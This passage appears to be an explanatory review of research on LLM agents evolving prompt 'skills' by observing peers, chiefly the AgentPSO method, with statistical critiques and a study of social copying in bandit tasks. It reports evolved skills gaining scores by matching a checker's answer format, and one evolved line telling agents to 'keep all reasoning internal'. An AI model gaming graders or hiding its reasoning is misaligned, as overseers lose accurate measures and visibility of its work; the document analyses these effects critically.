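All four agents first work alone. Agent A uses the rule that a quadratic equation has one real solution when its discriminant is zero. Here that means 16 − 4k = 0, so A answers k = 4. Agent B finds the same value, then reviews its work and notices that the rule applies only to quadratic equations. When k = 0, the equation becomes 4x + 1 = 0, which also has exactly one solution. B answers k = 0 and k = 4, which is correct. Hwang and colleagues keep the agents apart at this stage to attribute each result to the agent's own skill, which is harder after a debate.

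Agent A then receives its peer observation, which includes its own ten outputs and thirty from its peers, but not B's skill. The Reflect prompt contains instructions to compare A's performance with its peers', look for general improvements, and avoid overfitting to a single problem. A good direction would be "Before applying a rule, check what it assumes, and deal separately with any cases it excludes." "Check k = 0" would be a poor direction because it copies a detail of B's solution and would rarely help with other problems.

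VelocityUpdate combines the direction with A's previous velocity and the current and best skills. SkillUpdate then rewrites A's skill, perhaps as "Solve the problem step by step. Before applying a rule, check what it assumes, and work through any excluded cases separately."

If A had copied B's skill text instead, its new skill would be "First solve the problem, then review and improve the solution." That sentence doesn't mention assumptions or excluded cases, even though B's review happened to cover them.

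The difference could matter on another invented problem: for which real number r does 1 + r + r² + … + r⁹ equal 10? The only answer is r = 1, where the usual formula for the sum, (1 − r¹⁰)/(1 − r), doesn't apply. The skill based on the trace gives A a specific reason to test that value. With B's sentence, A would have to think of the test during its review. It might well do so, since both agents run on the same model and B thought of a similar test on the first problem. But B's sentence doesn't record what made the review work, so A would be relying on it going well again.

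Hwang and colleagues exclude skills from the peer observation to encourage this kind of learning from traces. They suggest that an agent might, for example, learn to check intermediate assumptions.

Finally, each agent tries its new skill on the 20 validation problems. The new skill becomes the agent's personal best only if it beats the previous best by more than one percentage point. The best of the four new skills has to beat the global best by the same margin to replace it. An agent continues from its new skill even if the score fell, just as a particle stays at its new position while its personal best remains on record.

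Hwang and colleagues use the margin to keep small or noisy fluctuations from displacing a good skill. But with 20 problems, each correct answer is worth five points, so a one-point margin excludes only ties, and one more correct answer is enough to replace a skill. A skill that solves 75% of problems in the long run will score below 65% or above 85% on about one in five random sets of 20. Testing skills on the same 20 problems removes some of this noise, but a skill can still become the global best by luck.

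When an agent gets all 20 validation problems right, the next iteration uses a different 20. The number of model calls that Hwang and colleagues report is too small to include retesting the old best skills on the new problems. If they skipped this retest, no later skill could beat one with a perfect score.

A full run on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, takes 2,200 calls to the model:

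| Stage | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the starting skills | 4 agents × 20 problems | 80 |
| Ten iterations | 10 × 4 agents × (10 training problems + 3 updates + 20 validation problems) | 1,320 |
| Final test | 4 agents × 200 problems | 800 |

Only 120 of these calls rewrite anything, and only 40 of those involve peers' traces. The total is a poor measure of how much text the model processes, since a Reflect call covering up to 40 traces counts the same as a call that solves one problem. In the final test, the agents answer separately and then vote, so they don't see one another's work.

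### How a peer's instruction still gets through

The exclusion applies only to Reflect. VelocityUpdate receives the full text of the global-best skill, which normally comes from one of the four agents and is therefore a peer's instruction for the other three. This happens from the first iteration, when the global best is one of the four starting sentences. If B's sentence scored highest, A would not see it during Reflect but would receive it in the next call, VelocityUpdate.

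At that point, only a written request discourages A from copying. The VelocityUpdate prompt calls for "lessons from the global best" and adds "Do not copy the personal best or global best directly." The SkillUpdate prompt also contains a request not to copy another skill verbatim, although the only skill it includes is the agent's own. The algorithm has no step that compares the new skill with the global best and rejects a close match.

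The 200-word limit on the velocity is not much of an obstacle either. One late skill that Hwang and colleagues print in full is about 140 words long, so it would fit within the limit.

Models often obey requests of this kind, but not reliably. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using forbidden words, as in the game Taboo. When given the forbidden words in advance, Gemma-3-4B complied 98.5% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 92.3%. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b complied only 72.2% of the time. A ban on particular words is also clearer than a request not to copy "directly", which leaves open how much rewording is enough.

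Hwang and colleagues give an example of how much of the global best can reach an agent's skill. They followed the agent that started with B's sentence and labelled each line of its later skills with its main sources. After the first iteration, they attributed two of the eight lines to the global best, both in combination with the self-reflective direction. After the third, they attributed three of ten lines to it, two of them along with other sources. After the ninth, they attributed five of ten lines to it and listed no other source for those five.

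One of those five lines is an instruction to classify the task and identify the governing principle before solving. It closely resembles the starting skill about stepping back to identify "the general principle or problem type", and the velocity from the same iteration includes a call for "a stronger step-back start". The wording has changed, so the request not to copy verbatim may have worked. But Hwang and colleagues label the content as coming from a skill text, not a peer's trace. This example covers only one agent, and labelling a line's main source involves judgement, so it can't establish how common such borrowing was. The agents did not all end up with the same skill. On average, their skills grew more similar to the final global best, but the similarity levelled off well short of a match.

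Another of the five lines could undermine peer observation. It tells the agent to reason carefully but "keep all reasoning internal". The solving prompt still requires a field for reasoning, but an agent that followed this line might write less in it. If the line spread through the global best, agents could learn less from one another's traces.

Sharing the global best saves the other agents from reconstructing a useful discovery from the traces, and a design that shares it can still benefit from a reflection step that the peer's wording doesn't influence. Hwang and colleagues also tried a version without either best skill, which removes this way of copying instructions. The full version of *AgentPSO* delays and discourages copying but doesn't prevent it.

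### Can an agent work out a hidden instruction?

An agent might also infer a peer's instruction from its outputs. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested this ability in *Instruction Induction* on 24 simple tasks, such as making words plural or rewriting sentences in formal language. They showed a model five inputs with their outputs, told it that a friend had written the outputs by following an instruction, and asked it to state the instruction. They then tested whether a model could do the task on 100 new inputs using only that instruction.

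InstructGPT's instructions scored 43.6 on this test, compared with 66.4 for instructions written by people and 6.5 for the original GPT-3's. Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* described a method in which a model proposes many instructions and a program keeps the one that scores best. These instructions did at least about as well as people's on all 24 tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so they can probably infer simple instructions easily.

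A few examples can still fit more than one instruction. Honovich and colleagues give the sentence "The coffee is too hot" with the output "The, too, hot". The instruction could be to list the words containing the letter T or the words with three letters. For the plural task, InstructGPT wrote an instruction to add "s" to every word, which works for "cat" but not for "child". Five examples were usually enough to resolve the ambiguity on these tasks, but Honovich and colleagues expected more complex instructions to be harder to recover.

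Reasoning traces give an agent more information than bare answers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) came closer to *AgentPSO*'s situation. Without showing a model the correct answers, it had the model write a strategy for each of three questions, then use the questions and strategies to write one instruction for the whole task. In 60 comparisons with instructions written from the questions alone, these instructions did better 44 times, tied three times and did worse 13 times. *D-Skill* (2026) likewise builds a skill from saved runs of a teacher and a student model without correctness labels. An *AgentPSO* agent gets ten traces from each peer in every iteration, more than the three strategies in *Strategy-Induct*, though Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using five questions instead of three.

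In these experiments, however, the goal was to write an instruction that works, not to recover the exact words of a hidden one. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from responses. In *PTP*, they point out that different prompts can lead to the same response and that one prompt can lead to different responses. Their method can produce several reconstructions that lead to similar responses. An agent can therefore behave like its peer without the original wording if another version has the same effect.

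Sometimes an agent may not have to infer a peer's instruction, because the peer's trace can repeat parts of it. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), reasoning models often included private details from their prompts in their reasoning, even when told to use placeholders. *AgentPSO*'s solving prompt contains no request to keep the skill out of the trace. Agent B could write "As instructed, I will now review my solution," and agent A would see it.

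On the other hand, *AgentPSO*'s agents can't test their guesses about a peer's skill. In *RevengeBench* (2026), models trying to reconstruct a hidden game-playing program can watch it play and also design opponents that reveal how it behaves in particular situations. In *AgentPSO*, if agent B's traces are consistent with two different instructions, agent A can't give B a problem that would distinguish them. Reflect's prompt also calls only for general improvements, not for a reconstruction of peers' skills.

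When a skill is withheld, other agents can therefore learn from the traces only the behaviour that is visible in them. If B's instruction to review its work never leads to a visible review, A can't infer the instruction, so a line that may be useless doesn't spread. The global-best skill isn't filtered this way, so its useless lines reach the other agents along with the useful ones.

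## What AgentPSO's results show

On GPT-5.4-mini, *AgentPSO* answered an average of 71.56% of problems correctly across five benchmarks, more than any of the 12 methods Hwang and colleagues compared it with. Each figure is a mean over three random seeds. The next best methods were a form of debate in which each agent keeps its own way of reasoning (68.31%) and GEPA (68.10%), which has a model read a system's attempts and rewrite the system's prompt. A single agent told to work step by step averaged 64.44%.

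*AgentPSO*'s lead varies a good deal between benchmarks. On DeepMath, where the agents practised, it scored 79.00% and GEPA scored 77.83%. GEPA involves no peers, so a system that studies only its own attempts may be able to achieve most of the gain there. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ordinary debate scored 95.93% and *AgentPSO* 94.00%. The two tied on the 2025 AIME. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, *AgentPSO* tied with a vote among four answers to a single prompt.

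At test time, *AgentPSO* uses four model calls per problem and took 23 seconds on average, while debate uses eight calls and took 43 seconds. The most informative baseline is a *static ensemble*, in which agents with the four unchanged starting skills answer separately and vote. It also uses four calls, and it differs from *AgentPSO* only in that its agents had no practice. In a single comparison, the static ensemble averaged 66.35% across the five benchmarks and *AgentPSO* averaged 71.98%.

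### Which parts of the update mattered

Hwang and colleagues repeated the practice on DeepMath with parts of the update removed. The main versions differ in whether agents received the self-reflective direction, which comes from reasoning traces, and whether they received the texts of the personal-best and global-best skills.

| What guided the updates | Accuracy of the vote | At least one agent right |
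|---|---|---|
| Nothing (static ensemble) | 72.5% | not reported |
| Best-skill texts only | 72.5% | 80.5% |
| Self-reflective direction only | 76.0% | 81.5% |
| Both | 79.5% | 87.0% |

After ten rounds of practice with the best-skill texts alone, the agents scored the same as the static ensemble. Versions with only one of the two best skills scored 73.0% and 72.0%. The self-reflective direction alone raised the score by 3.5 points, and adding the best-skill texts, which had produced no gain by themselves, raised it by another 3.5.

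This pattern partly supports the reasoning behind the design, since an agent may learn from the traces which of its own mistakes a winning text would prevent. But the best result came from using traces and texts together, which is evidence against excluding instructions altogether.

The prompt for the version with only best-skill texts still discourages copying, so that version doesn't test it. Plain copying would mean giving all four agents the global-best skill and letting them vote, but none of the tested versions did this. The closest result comes from a debate in which all four agents used the finished global-best skill. They scored 76.5% on DeepMath, compared with 69.0% for a debate with the ordinary prompts, so a skill copied word for word can be quite useful.

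Removing the self-reflective direction removes both the peers' work and the agent's reflection on its own traces. The agents in the full version may therefore have learned largely from rereading their own traces. GEPA's score makes this a serious possibility.

Other variations are less informative about peers. When the velocity was removed and the model rewrote each skill directly, accuracy fell to 78.0%, a loss of three problems. The velocity seems mainly to have kept the skills stable, since large rewrites made up 15.0% of updates with it and 32.5% without it. Accuracy on DeepMath rose as the population grew from two agents to four, then fell slightly with five. Hwang and colleagues attribute the rise to more varied peers, but it may also come from voting, since more agents make a better vote and two agents that disagree have no majority.

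### Fourteen problems out of 200

The seven points between the full method and the static ensemble amount to 159 correct answers against 145. A standard way to judge such a gap treats the two scores as independent samples and calculates the standard error of their difference:

√(0.795 × 0.205 / 200 + 0.725 × 0.275 / 200) ≈ 0.043

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.3 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 15 points, which just includes zero.

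The 3.5-point differences in the ablation are much less certain. The claim that the best-skill texts help only alongside traces rests on comparing a 3.5-point gain with traces to no gain without them. That comparison combines the errors of all four scores, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Both groups answered the same problems, some of which are easy or hard for everyone, so a paired calculation, which uses only the problems on which the groups differed, is better. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested a prompt written by GEPA against a one-line prompt on 250 MATH problems, using Qwen3.8-27B. Both prompts led to a correct answer on 204 problems, only GEPA's on 22, only the one-line prompt on three, and neither on 21. The gain was 7.6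 points, close to *AgentPSO*'s seven, with a paired interval of 4.0 to 11.6. The unpaired formula would have given roughly 1.7 to 13.5.

The totals in *AgentPSO* fit many splits. If the evolved agents solved 20 problems that the static ensemble missed, and missed six that it solved, the paired interval would be about 2 to 12 points, which is fairly convincing. If those counts were 40 and 26, the interval would be about −1 to 15, no better than before. Hwang and colleagues could settle this by releasing per-problem results.

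Paired results would still describe only one set of evolved skills, and a new run of the same method would produce different ones. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation across 1,030 runs of seven methods that evolve prompts, skills, memories or agent software. *AgentPSO* was not among them. The score from running a method once and testing the result once typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Scores vary because some runs produce better skills than others, and because the same skill scores differently from test to test.

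With s as the standard deviation of a single run's score, the number of runs needed for each of two methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ points is about:

N = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × s²

If s is 3 points, detecting a seven-point gap takes three runs of each version, and detecting a 3.5-point gap takes 12. Hwang and colleagues used three seeds for their main comparison, which is more than most such studies use. Only six of the 171 published results that Zeng and colleagues surveyed averaged over more than one run. *AgentPSO*'s score on DeepMath was fairly stable across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, although the figure was 1.76 for GEPA and 3.21 for DSPy, another prompt optimiser. The ablation has only one score for each version. Its seven-point gap is probably real, but the order of the versions in between could easily change if it were rerun.

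### Better agents or a better vote

If agents learn reasoning from their peers, their skills should help on tasks they never practised. Hwang and colleagues tested this by using skills evolved on DeepMath to solve BBH tasks, and vice versa, and comparing the results with debate. Agents with skills from BBH scored 75.0% on DeepMath, against 69.0% for debate, and those with skills from DeepMath scored 85.5% on BBH, against 84.0%.

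Debate is a weak baseline here, since a static ensemble that votes without discussion did better on both benchmarks, scoring 72.5% on DeepMath and 85.0% on BBH. The transferred skills solved five more problems out of 200 than the ensemble in one transfer direction and one more in the other. Neither gain is distinguishable from chance.

The individual agents may not have improved at all. On unfamiliar tasks, the evolved agents were individually no better than single agents with the four starting skills, and perhaps slightly worse. Agents with skills from BBH averaged 66.13% on DeepMath when scored one by one, compared with about 67.8% for single agents with the starting skills. Agents with DeepMath skills averaged 82.75% on BBH, compared with about 84.1%. The evolved agents did well as a group because they made different mistakes, which the vote could cancel out. Voting raised the accuracy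 of the BBH-trained agents on DeepMath by almost nine points.

Agents that had practised on DeepMath did better on it individually, averaging 72.75%, and voting added nearly seven points. Voting still helped because the agents' skills had not all become copies of the global best. A more thorough exchange of instructions might have made the average agent stronger but voting less useful.

The case for transfer is stronger within mathematics. Hwang and colleagues took the agents that had practised on DeepMath and tested them on three other sets of mathematics problems without further practice. The evolved agents solved eight more of the 500 problems in MATH than the static ensemble did, three more of the 30 in the 2025 AIME, and 22 more of the 272 in Minerva. In total, they solved 33 more of the 802 problems, a gain of 4.1 percentage points with an unpaired interval of 0.6 to 7.6 points.

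Two-thirds of that gain comes from Minerva, where the static ensemble did surprisingly badly. A single agent told to work step by step scored 38.97% there, but the vote among four different starting skills scored only 34.56%, and a vote among four answers to one prompt scored 28.19%. Voting rarely lowers accuracy that much when agents disagree only about which answer is right. One possible cause is that the agents wrote equivalent answers in different forms, which would split the vote or lead the checker to misgrade them. *AgentPSO* averaged 41.79% over three seeds, 7.2 points above the static ensemble but only 2.8 points above the single agent.

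The skills also helped somewhat inside other procedures. In *Mixture-of-Agents*, some agents propose solutions and others combine them. Giving the proposers different evolved skills raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.5% on DeepMath, from 27.57% to 29.78% on Minerva, and from 77.5% to 82.5% on BBH. In debate, the global-best skill raised accuracy by 3.7 points on Minerva but did not improve it on BBH.

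### Other models and medical questions

Trying a skill on another model tests whether it contains more than wording that happens to suit GPT-5.4-mini. Hwang and colleagues gave the evolved skills to Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged 58.37% with them, compared with between 52.83% and 55.51% with the four starting skills.

This comparison appears to give *AgentPSO* an advantage. Each starting skill ran on a single agent, whereas the evolved result comes from the final population of skills, and *AgentPSO* normally takes a vote among four agents. On GPT-5.4-mini, voting without evolution raised the starting skills' score on DeepMath from an average of about 67.8% to 72.5%. A vote among four Claude agents with the starting skills might close much of the gap.

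The gain that carried over from one model to the other was also mainly on DeepMath, the benchmark where the skills had evolved. Claude scored 70.5% there with the evolved skills and at most 63.5% with any of the four starting skills. Its score was level on MATH and slightly higher on the AIME and BBH. On Minerva it scored 33.46%, lower than with any of the starting skills.

The evolved skills also raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, a model with publicly available weights. However, *AgentPSO*'s solving prompt requires a JSON object with labelled fields for the reasoning and the answer. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requiring structured output worsened reasoning in every open-weight model tested, while recent closed models were largely unaffected. Qwen's baselines may therefore understate its ability. In the tests for *The Format Tax*, changing only the content of the prompt did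 not recover the lost accuracy, so the evolved skills may not have recovered it either. Crediting the gain to transferred reasoning would still require a comparison under the same format, with the same number of agents voting.

*AgentPSO* failed most clearly on medical questions. After practice on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions, it answered 36.0% correctly, while debate answered 43.5% correctly. On MedBullets, a second medical benchmark, *AgentPSO* scored 84.5% and debate scored 86.0%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that these questions depend more on medical knowledge, which a rewritten skill doesn't supply.

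*AgentPSO* also reports that its population included at least one agent with the right answer on 52.5% of MedXpertQA questions, against 47.5% for debate. This measure favours agents that don't communicate, because four independent guesses at a multiple-choice question cover more options than four answers from agents that have read one another's work and converged. Having a right answer in the population is also of little practical use unless someone can tell which agent is right. Results for a static ensemble would show whether practice increased this coverage or the starting skills already provided it.

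### Reasoning or formatting

To see how the skills had changed, Hwang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini classify every update on DeepMath that became an agent's personal best. An update could fall into several categories. Formatting covers the form of the answer, such as whether to give a value or an equation. Verification covers checks of assumptions, arithmetic and special cases. Strategy covers identifying the type of problem and choosing a method. Generic advice calls for clarity or care without naming a specific behaviour.

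| What guided the updates | Accepted updates | Formatting | Verification | Strategy | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-skill texts and self-reflective direction | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Both best-skill texts, no direction | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Personal-best text only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Global-best text only | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-reflective direction only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

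Formatting was the only kind of content that the agents got solely by studying traces. It was in every accepted update in the full method, but in none when the self-reflective direction, which draws on traces, was removed. Verification and strategy appeared in both cases. All five accepted updates guided by the two best-skill texts alone included verification, so the traces made it more frequent only because more updates were accepted.

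Suppose one agent writes 0.5, another writes 1/2, and the checker accepts only the fraction. Their reasoning is equally good, so if the first agent were asked why its peer did better, it would be right to point to the form of the answer.

The skill that Hwang and colleagues tracked through practice, which began as Agent B's sentence, contains a lot of this material. After the first iteration, it includes instructions to check whether the answer should be an expression, an equation or a plain value, and to remove stray wording, braces and JSON, even though the solving prompt requires JSON. After the ninth iteration, four of its ten lines concern only the form of the answer, including an instruction to match "the benchmark's expected shape exactly".

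Formatting can produce gains far larger than *AgentPSO*'s. Zeng and colleagues examined large gains reported for other methods. For each benchmark, they picked the instruction that seemed most responsible and added only that to the original prompt. Across 27 pairings of a model with a benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain. On the 2025 AIME, an evolved prompt raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 32.0% to 87.3%, and adding only a rule about giving the answer in the requested form raised it to 86.7%. The checker had accepted only a bare whole number. After Zeng and colleagues repaired it to recognise equivalent answers, the model scored 85.8% with the original prompt and 87.7% with the evolved one. Across all the benchmarks they repaired, the median gain shrank from 17.6 points to 0.8.

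*AgentPSO*'s own figures look odd next to that AIME result. A single step-by-step agent using GPT-5.4-mini, a larger model than GPT-5.4 nano, scored only 38.89% on the same competition. Differences in how long each model could reason may explain this. Another possible explanation is that the checker rejected correct answers. In that case, part of *AgentPSO*'s ten-point gain over the static ensemble on the AIME would come from agents learning to write answers in a form the checker could read.

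Giummarra and colleagues saw a similar effect when GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH. The new prompt required exact values instead of decimals and a specific format for multiple-choice answers, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now did match.

However, the full method accepted 11 updates that included verification and nine that included strategy, and their content is often substantial. The final example skill includes instructions to identify the governing principle, to check existence, uniqueness and boundary conditions, and to avoid generalising from part of a structure in abstract algebra. An agent that followed them would catch the excluded case in the equation with k = 0. Advice about format can also change how a model reasons. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), GEPA's prompts raised the share of outputs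 with visible reasoning before the answer from 2.7% to 38.9%, although they still asked for only a JSON object. Those prompts scored higher on multi-step questions, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the added reasoning.

Some improvements also remain under a better checker. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, Zeng and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points after the checker was repaired, and they traced it to better searching. Part of *AgentPSO*'s gain could likewise be a real improvement.

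The counts in the table can't decide between the two cases. They record what the instructions were about, not which answers changed because of them, and some accepted updates were probably lucky. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how much the best of k equally good candidates will seem to improve on n validation problems:

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here σ is the spread of the score differences on individual problems, which was 0.24 in one of their mathematics runs. *AgentPSO* tries 40 new skills on 20 problems at a time. If σ were the same, the best skill would appear to gain about 15 points by luck alone. Their simulations gave somewhat smaller figures than the formula, and changing the validation problems during practice complicates the estimate, but the noise is clearly large. In one of their own runs, a method that edits skill files raised the score by 15.6 points on the 100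 questions used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on new questions.

Such noise may itself favour formatting changes. On a set of 20 problems, a change that helps with nearly all of them can stand out, while a good method for one branch of algebra may affect only one. Zeng and colleagues saw this effect with spreadsheets. A rule to write values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points under a faulty checker, and all eight runs of one method with GPT-5.4 nano produced it. Under the repaired checker, the rule added only about six points, and only two of 12 evolved skills led agents to follow it.

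The version of *AgentPSO* with only the self-reflective direction is puzzling for the same reason. It accepted only two updates. If the classified runs are the ones behind the accuracy figures, at least two of the four final agents were still using their starting skills, because final agents use their personal-best skills. Either revising one or two skills helped the group solve seven more problems than the static ensemble, or much of the 3.5-point gain was chance.

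Two simple checks would help show whether the agents' reasoning improved. One is to regrade the existing answers by mathematical equivalence, regardless of how they are written. The other is to add one sentence about answer format to the four starting skills and rerun the static ensemble. If that ensemble scored close to 79.5%, the agents would have learned little from their peers beyond the answer format the checker accepts. If a gap remained, it would be much stronger evidence of improved reasoning than any result so far.

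### The missing experiment

These tests don't show whether agents should see their peers' instructions. Hwang and colleagues never compared showing peers' skills with hiding them, since every version of *AgentPSO* left them out of the peer observation. The ablation removed the best skills from a later step, where the model received one or two high-scoring skills, not the whole population's skills alongside the work they had produced.

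A direct test would vary two things separately, whether agents see their peers' instructions and whether they see their peers' traces.

| | Peers' traces hidden | Peers' traces shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Peers' instructions hidden** | The agent studies only its own work | *AgentPSO*'s peer observation |
| **Peers' instructions shown** | The agent sees what its peers were told and how they scored | The agent sees what its peers were told and what they did |

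Agents in all four groups would keep their own traces and learn which of their own answers were correct, so the top-left group would be a proper control for learning without peers, which the published ablation lacks. Agents in every group would also see their peers' scores, so that those shown instructions know which ones did well. The experimenters would also have to match the number of tokens across groups, because showing both kinds of material makes the prompt much longer.

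The global-best skill would give agents a set of instructions to read even in the groups where instructions are hidden, so the cleanest version of the experiment leaves it out of every group. A second run that restores it would show whether hiding the other instructions still matters when agents receive the best ones anyway.

If Hwang and colleagues' reason for hiding instructions is right, agents that see their peers' instructions should write skills closer to their peers' wording. They should also do at least as well on the practice tasks as agents that see only traces, but worse on new ones. If agents that see both instructions and traces did as well or better on new tasks, there would be no reason to withhold the instructions. Instructions may also help only alongside traces, as the best-skill texts seemed to in the ablation. The experimenters should score agents individually as well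 as by vote, because shared instructions could improve each agent while making the group too uniform for voting to help.

Each run in this design helps estimate the effects of both instructions and traces. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, six runs per group would be enough to detect an average effect of 3.5 points from showing instructions. At 2,200 calls per run, that is about 53,000 model calls. Detecting a 3.5-point difference in that effect between runs with and without visible traces would take about 24 runs per group and 211,000 calls, compared with the more than 10 million that Zeng and colleagues used.

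## What happens when agents can copy instructions

Jha and colleagues gave agents roughly the reverse of *AgentPSO*'s peer observation. An agent can see a peer's skill and the score the peer earned with it, but not the peer's written reasoning. Each agent solves its own tasks for its own reward, and nobody asks it to cooperate. In each round, it can improve a skill by itself, copy one from a peer, or do neither. It then chooses any skill it holds to use on a task. All of this uses tokens, including thinking about whom to copy.

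### Learning more or spending less

Copying tends to look good when nobody counts the work that went into the copied skill. Jha and colleagues add up the tokens of every agent in the population, so the agent that found a skill pays for the search, and those that copy it pay only to acquire and use it. They then compare agents that can see one another ("social") with an equal number that can't ("solo") at the same total spending, C. The difference is the *social advantage at matched cost*:

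ΔJ(C) = J(social; C) − J(solo; C)

J is the average expected reward of the skills agents use in the last round before the population's spending exceeds C. Solo agents also search in parallel, so a social population can't achieve a higher J merely by having more searchers.

*Efficiency* is a different measure, the reward per token over a whole run. Jha and colleagues explain the difference with two students preparing for an exam. One studies alone and would score 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. The other learns from a friend and stops after five hours, with a score of 80%. The second student's score per hour is almost twice as high, but both students would score 80% after five hours. The second student was more efficient because they stopped when further study would have added little. To have learned more *effectively*, they would have needed a higher score than the first student at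 five hours.

### Ten agents and 25 options

The simplest experiment used a *bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option's payoffs varied around a fixed average. Before choosing, a social agent could look up one peer's choice and payoff from the previous round. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round, and an agent that used them all before choosing earned nothing.

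An option in a bandit problem has no wording to misread or method to understand, so agents always copy it exactly. If copying fails here, the cause is when and how much the agents copy.

Jha and colleagues first tested whether looking at peers' choices helps, using two simple algorithms and no language model. The solo algorithm estimates each option's payoff, adds a bonus for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. The social algorithm uses the same rule first to decide whose choices to look at and then to choose an option. Over 100 rounds, it earned 25.68 more per agent than the solo algorithm, mainly by finding good options sooner.

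The language models did not manage this. Each figure in the table compares social with solo agents on the same model, and ± gives the standard error.

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

Seeing peers reduced all three models' reward per token by 30% to 52%, but only GPT-OSS-20B's drop is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. None of the differences at matched token use is significant. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much reward as before but used more tokens.

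In 93.2% of the cases that allow a comparison, the option a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied had a higher average payoff than the best option the agent had found by itself. Other language-model agents have copied less selectively. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents guessed locations on a grid and could see others' guesses. Language-model agents copied 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and the models' copying had the weakest connection to payoff of any group.

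A population can do poorly even when each agent benefits from copying. Suppose ten agents have tried 20 of the 25 options between them and now all switch to the best of those. Nearly every agent improves immediately. But they have stopped exploring, and there is a one in five chance that the best option is among the five nobody has tried. GPT-OSS-20B's social populations did quickly settle on far fewer options than its solo populations.

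Qwen's social agents used so many tokens reasoning about peers that they made a valid choice in only 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% for its solo agents.

### Rogers' paradox

Biologists and anthropologists have studied the conflict between copying and discovery for decades. The best-known result comes from the anthropologist Alan Rogers, who was studying whether natural selection limits what people learn from one another (*Does biology constrain culture*, 1988). *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises his model, in which the best behaviour changes from time to time. Some individuals put in the effort to find it themselves, while others copy the previous generation with little effort and may pick up a behaviour that no longer works.

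A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. The right behaviour is worth 10, finding it costs 4, and the world changes with a probability of 0.1 per generation. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, so they end up with 6. A copier gets it free, but only if the world hasn't changed and the individual it copied had it. If p is the share of copiers in the population, the share q of copiers with the right behaviour settles where

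q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pq]

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, so q is close to 0.9 and a copier earns about 9. Copying therefore spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and q falls. When five-sixths of the population copies, q is 0.6 and a copier earns 6, the same as an individual learner. Copying stops spreading there, and the average payoff is 6, the same as if nobody copied. This result, in which each copier had a good reason to start but the population gained nothing, is called *Rogers' paradox*.

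The paradox depends on copiers that use whatever they find without checking it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* also describes a "critical" learner, which tests what it copies and searches on its own if the copy fails. Such learners do raise the population's average, because testing brings in new information. In a well-known tournament of learning strategies, the successful strategies copied most of the time, but they did it well.

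Jha and colleagues link their agents' narrow search to Rogers, but unlike in his model, the payoffs in their main bandit never change. A copied option therefore never goes out of date, and the only loss comes from options that nobody discovers. They also ran a version with effectively unlimited options, in which agents discovered fewer options when they could see peers, for all three models. With fixed payoffs, GPT-OSS-20B's social agents nonetheless earned 0.82 more than its solo agents (standard error 0.47). The difference was 0.05 when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and −0.03 when they changed every ten. The standard errors are too large for firm conclusions, but the pattern is consistent with Rogers' model.

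### Why the obvious fixes didn't help

Jha and colleagues separately tested remedies for two possible problems with social agents, exploring too little and running out of tokens. They applied each remedy to both social and solo agents. One reserved half of each agent's tokens for making its choice. The other blocked agents from looking at peers in a random 15% of cases and made them pick an option they had neither tried nor seen, if one remained.

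As intended, reserving tokens raised the share of rounds with a valid choice by 19.5 percentage points for Qwen's social agents, and forced exploration widened the range of options that GPT-OSS-20B's social agents used. But neither change gave social agents a reliable lead over solo agents under the same rule.

Ministral's results suggest part of the reason. Forced exploration was meant to help social agents, but it raised their average reward by only 0.33, compared with 1.03 for solo agents. It also made agents more likely to run out of tokens, and the share of valid choices fell by 12.1 points among social agents and 3.6 among solo agents. Social agents already have to consider their peers' results as well as their own, and the instruction to explore gives them more to think about.

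Jha and colleagues argue that the remaining difficulty is judgement. An agent has to weigh what it has seen from peers against what it has found itself, and decide whether looking at either again is worth the tokens. The simple algorithm does this with a formula. The models had to reason it out in every round, which used more tokens and led to worse decisions.

Another experiment shows how easily a comparison can overstate the benefit of copying from peers. Agents scheduled jobs using one of eight fixed written procedures. In the original design, solo agents had to keep the procedure they started with, while social agents could pick up better ones from peers. The social agents did better, but most of their advantage disappeared once solo agents could also acquire any of the eight, so peers had helped mainly by being the only source of better procedures.

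### Copying skills that agents can improve

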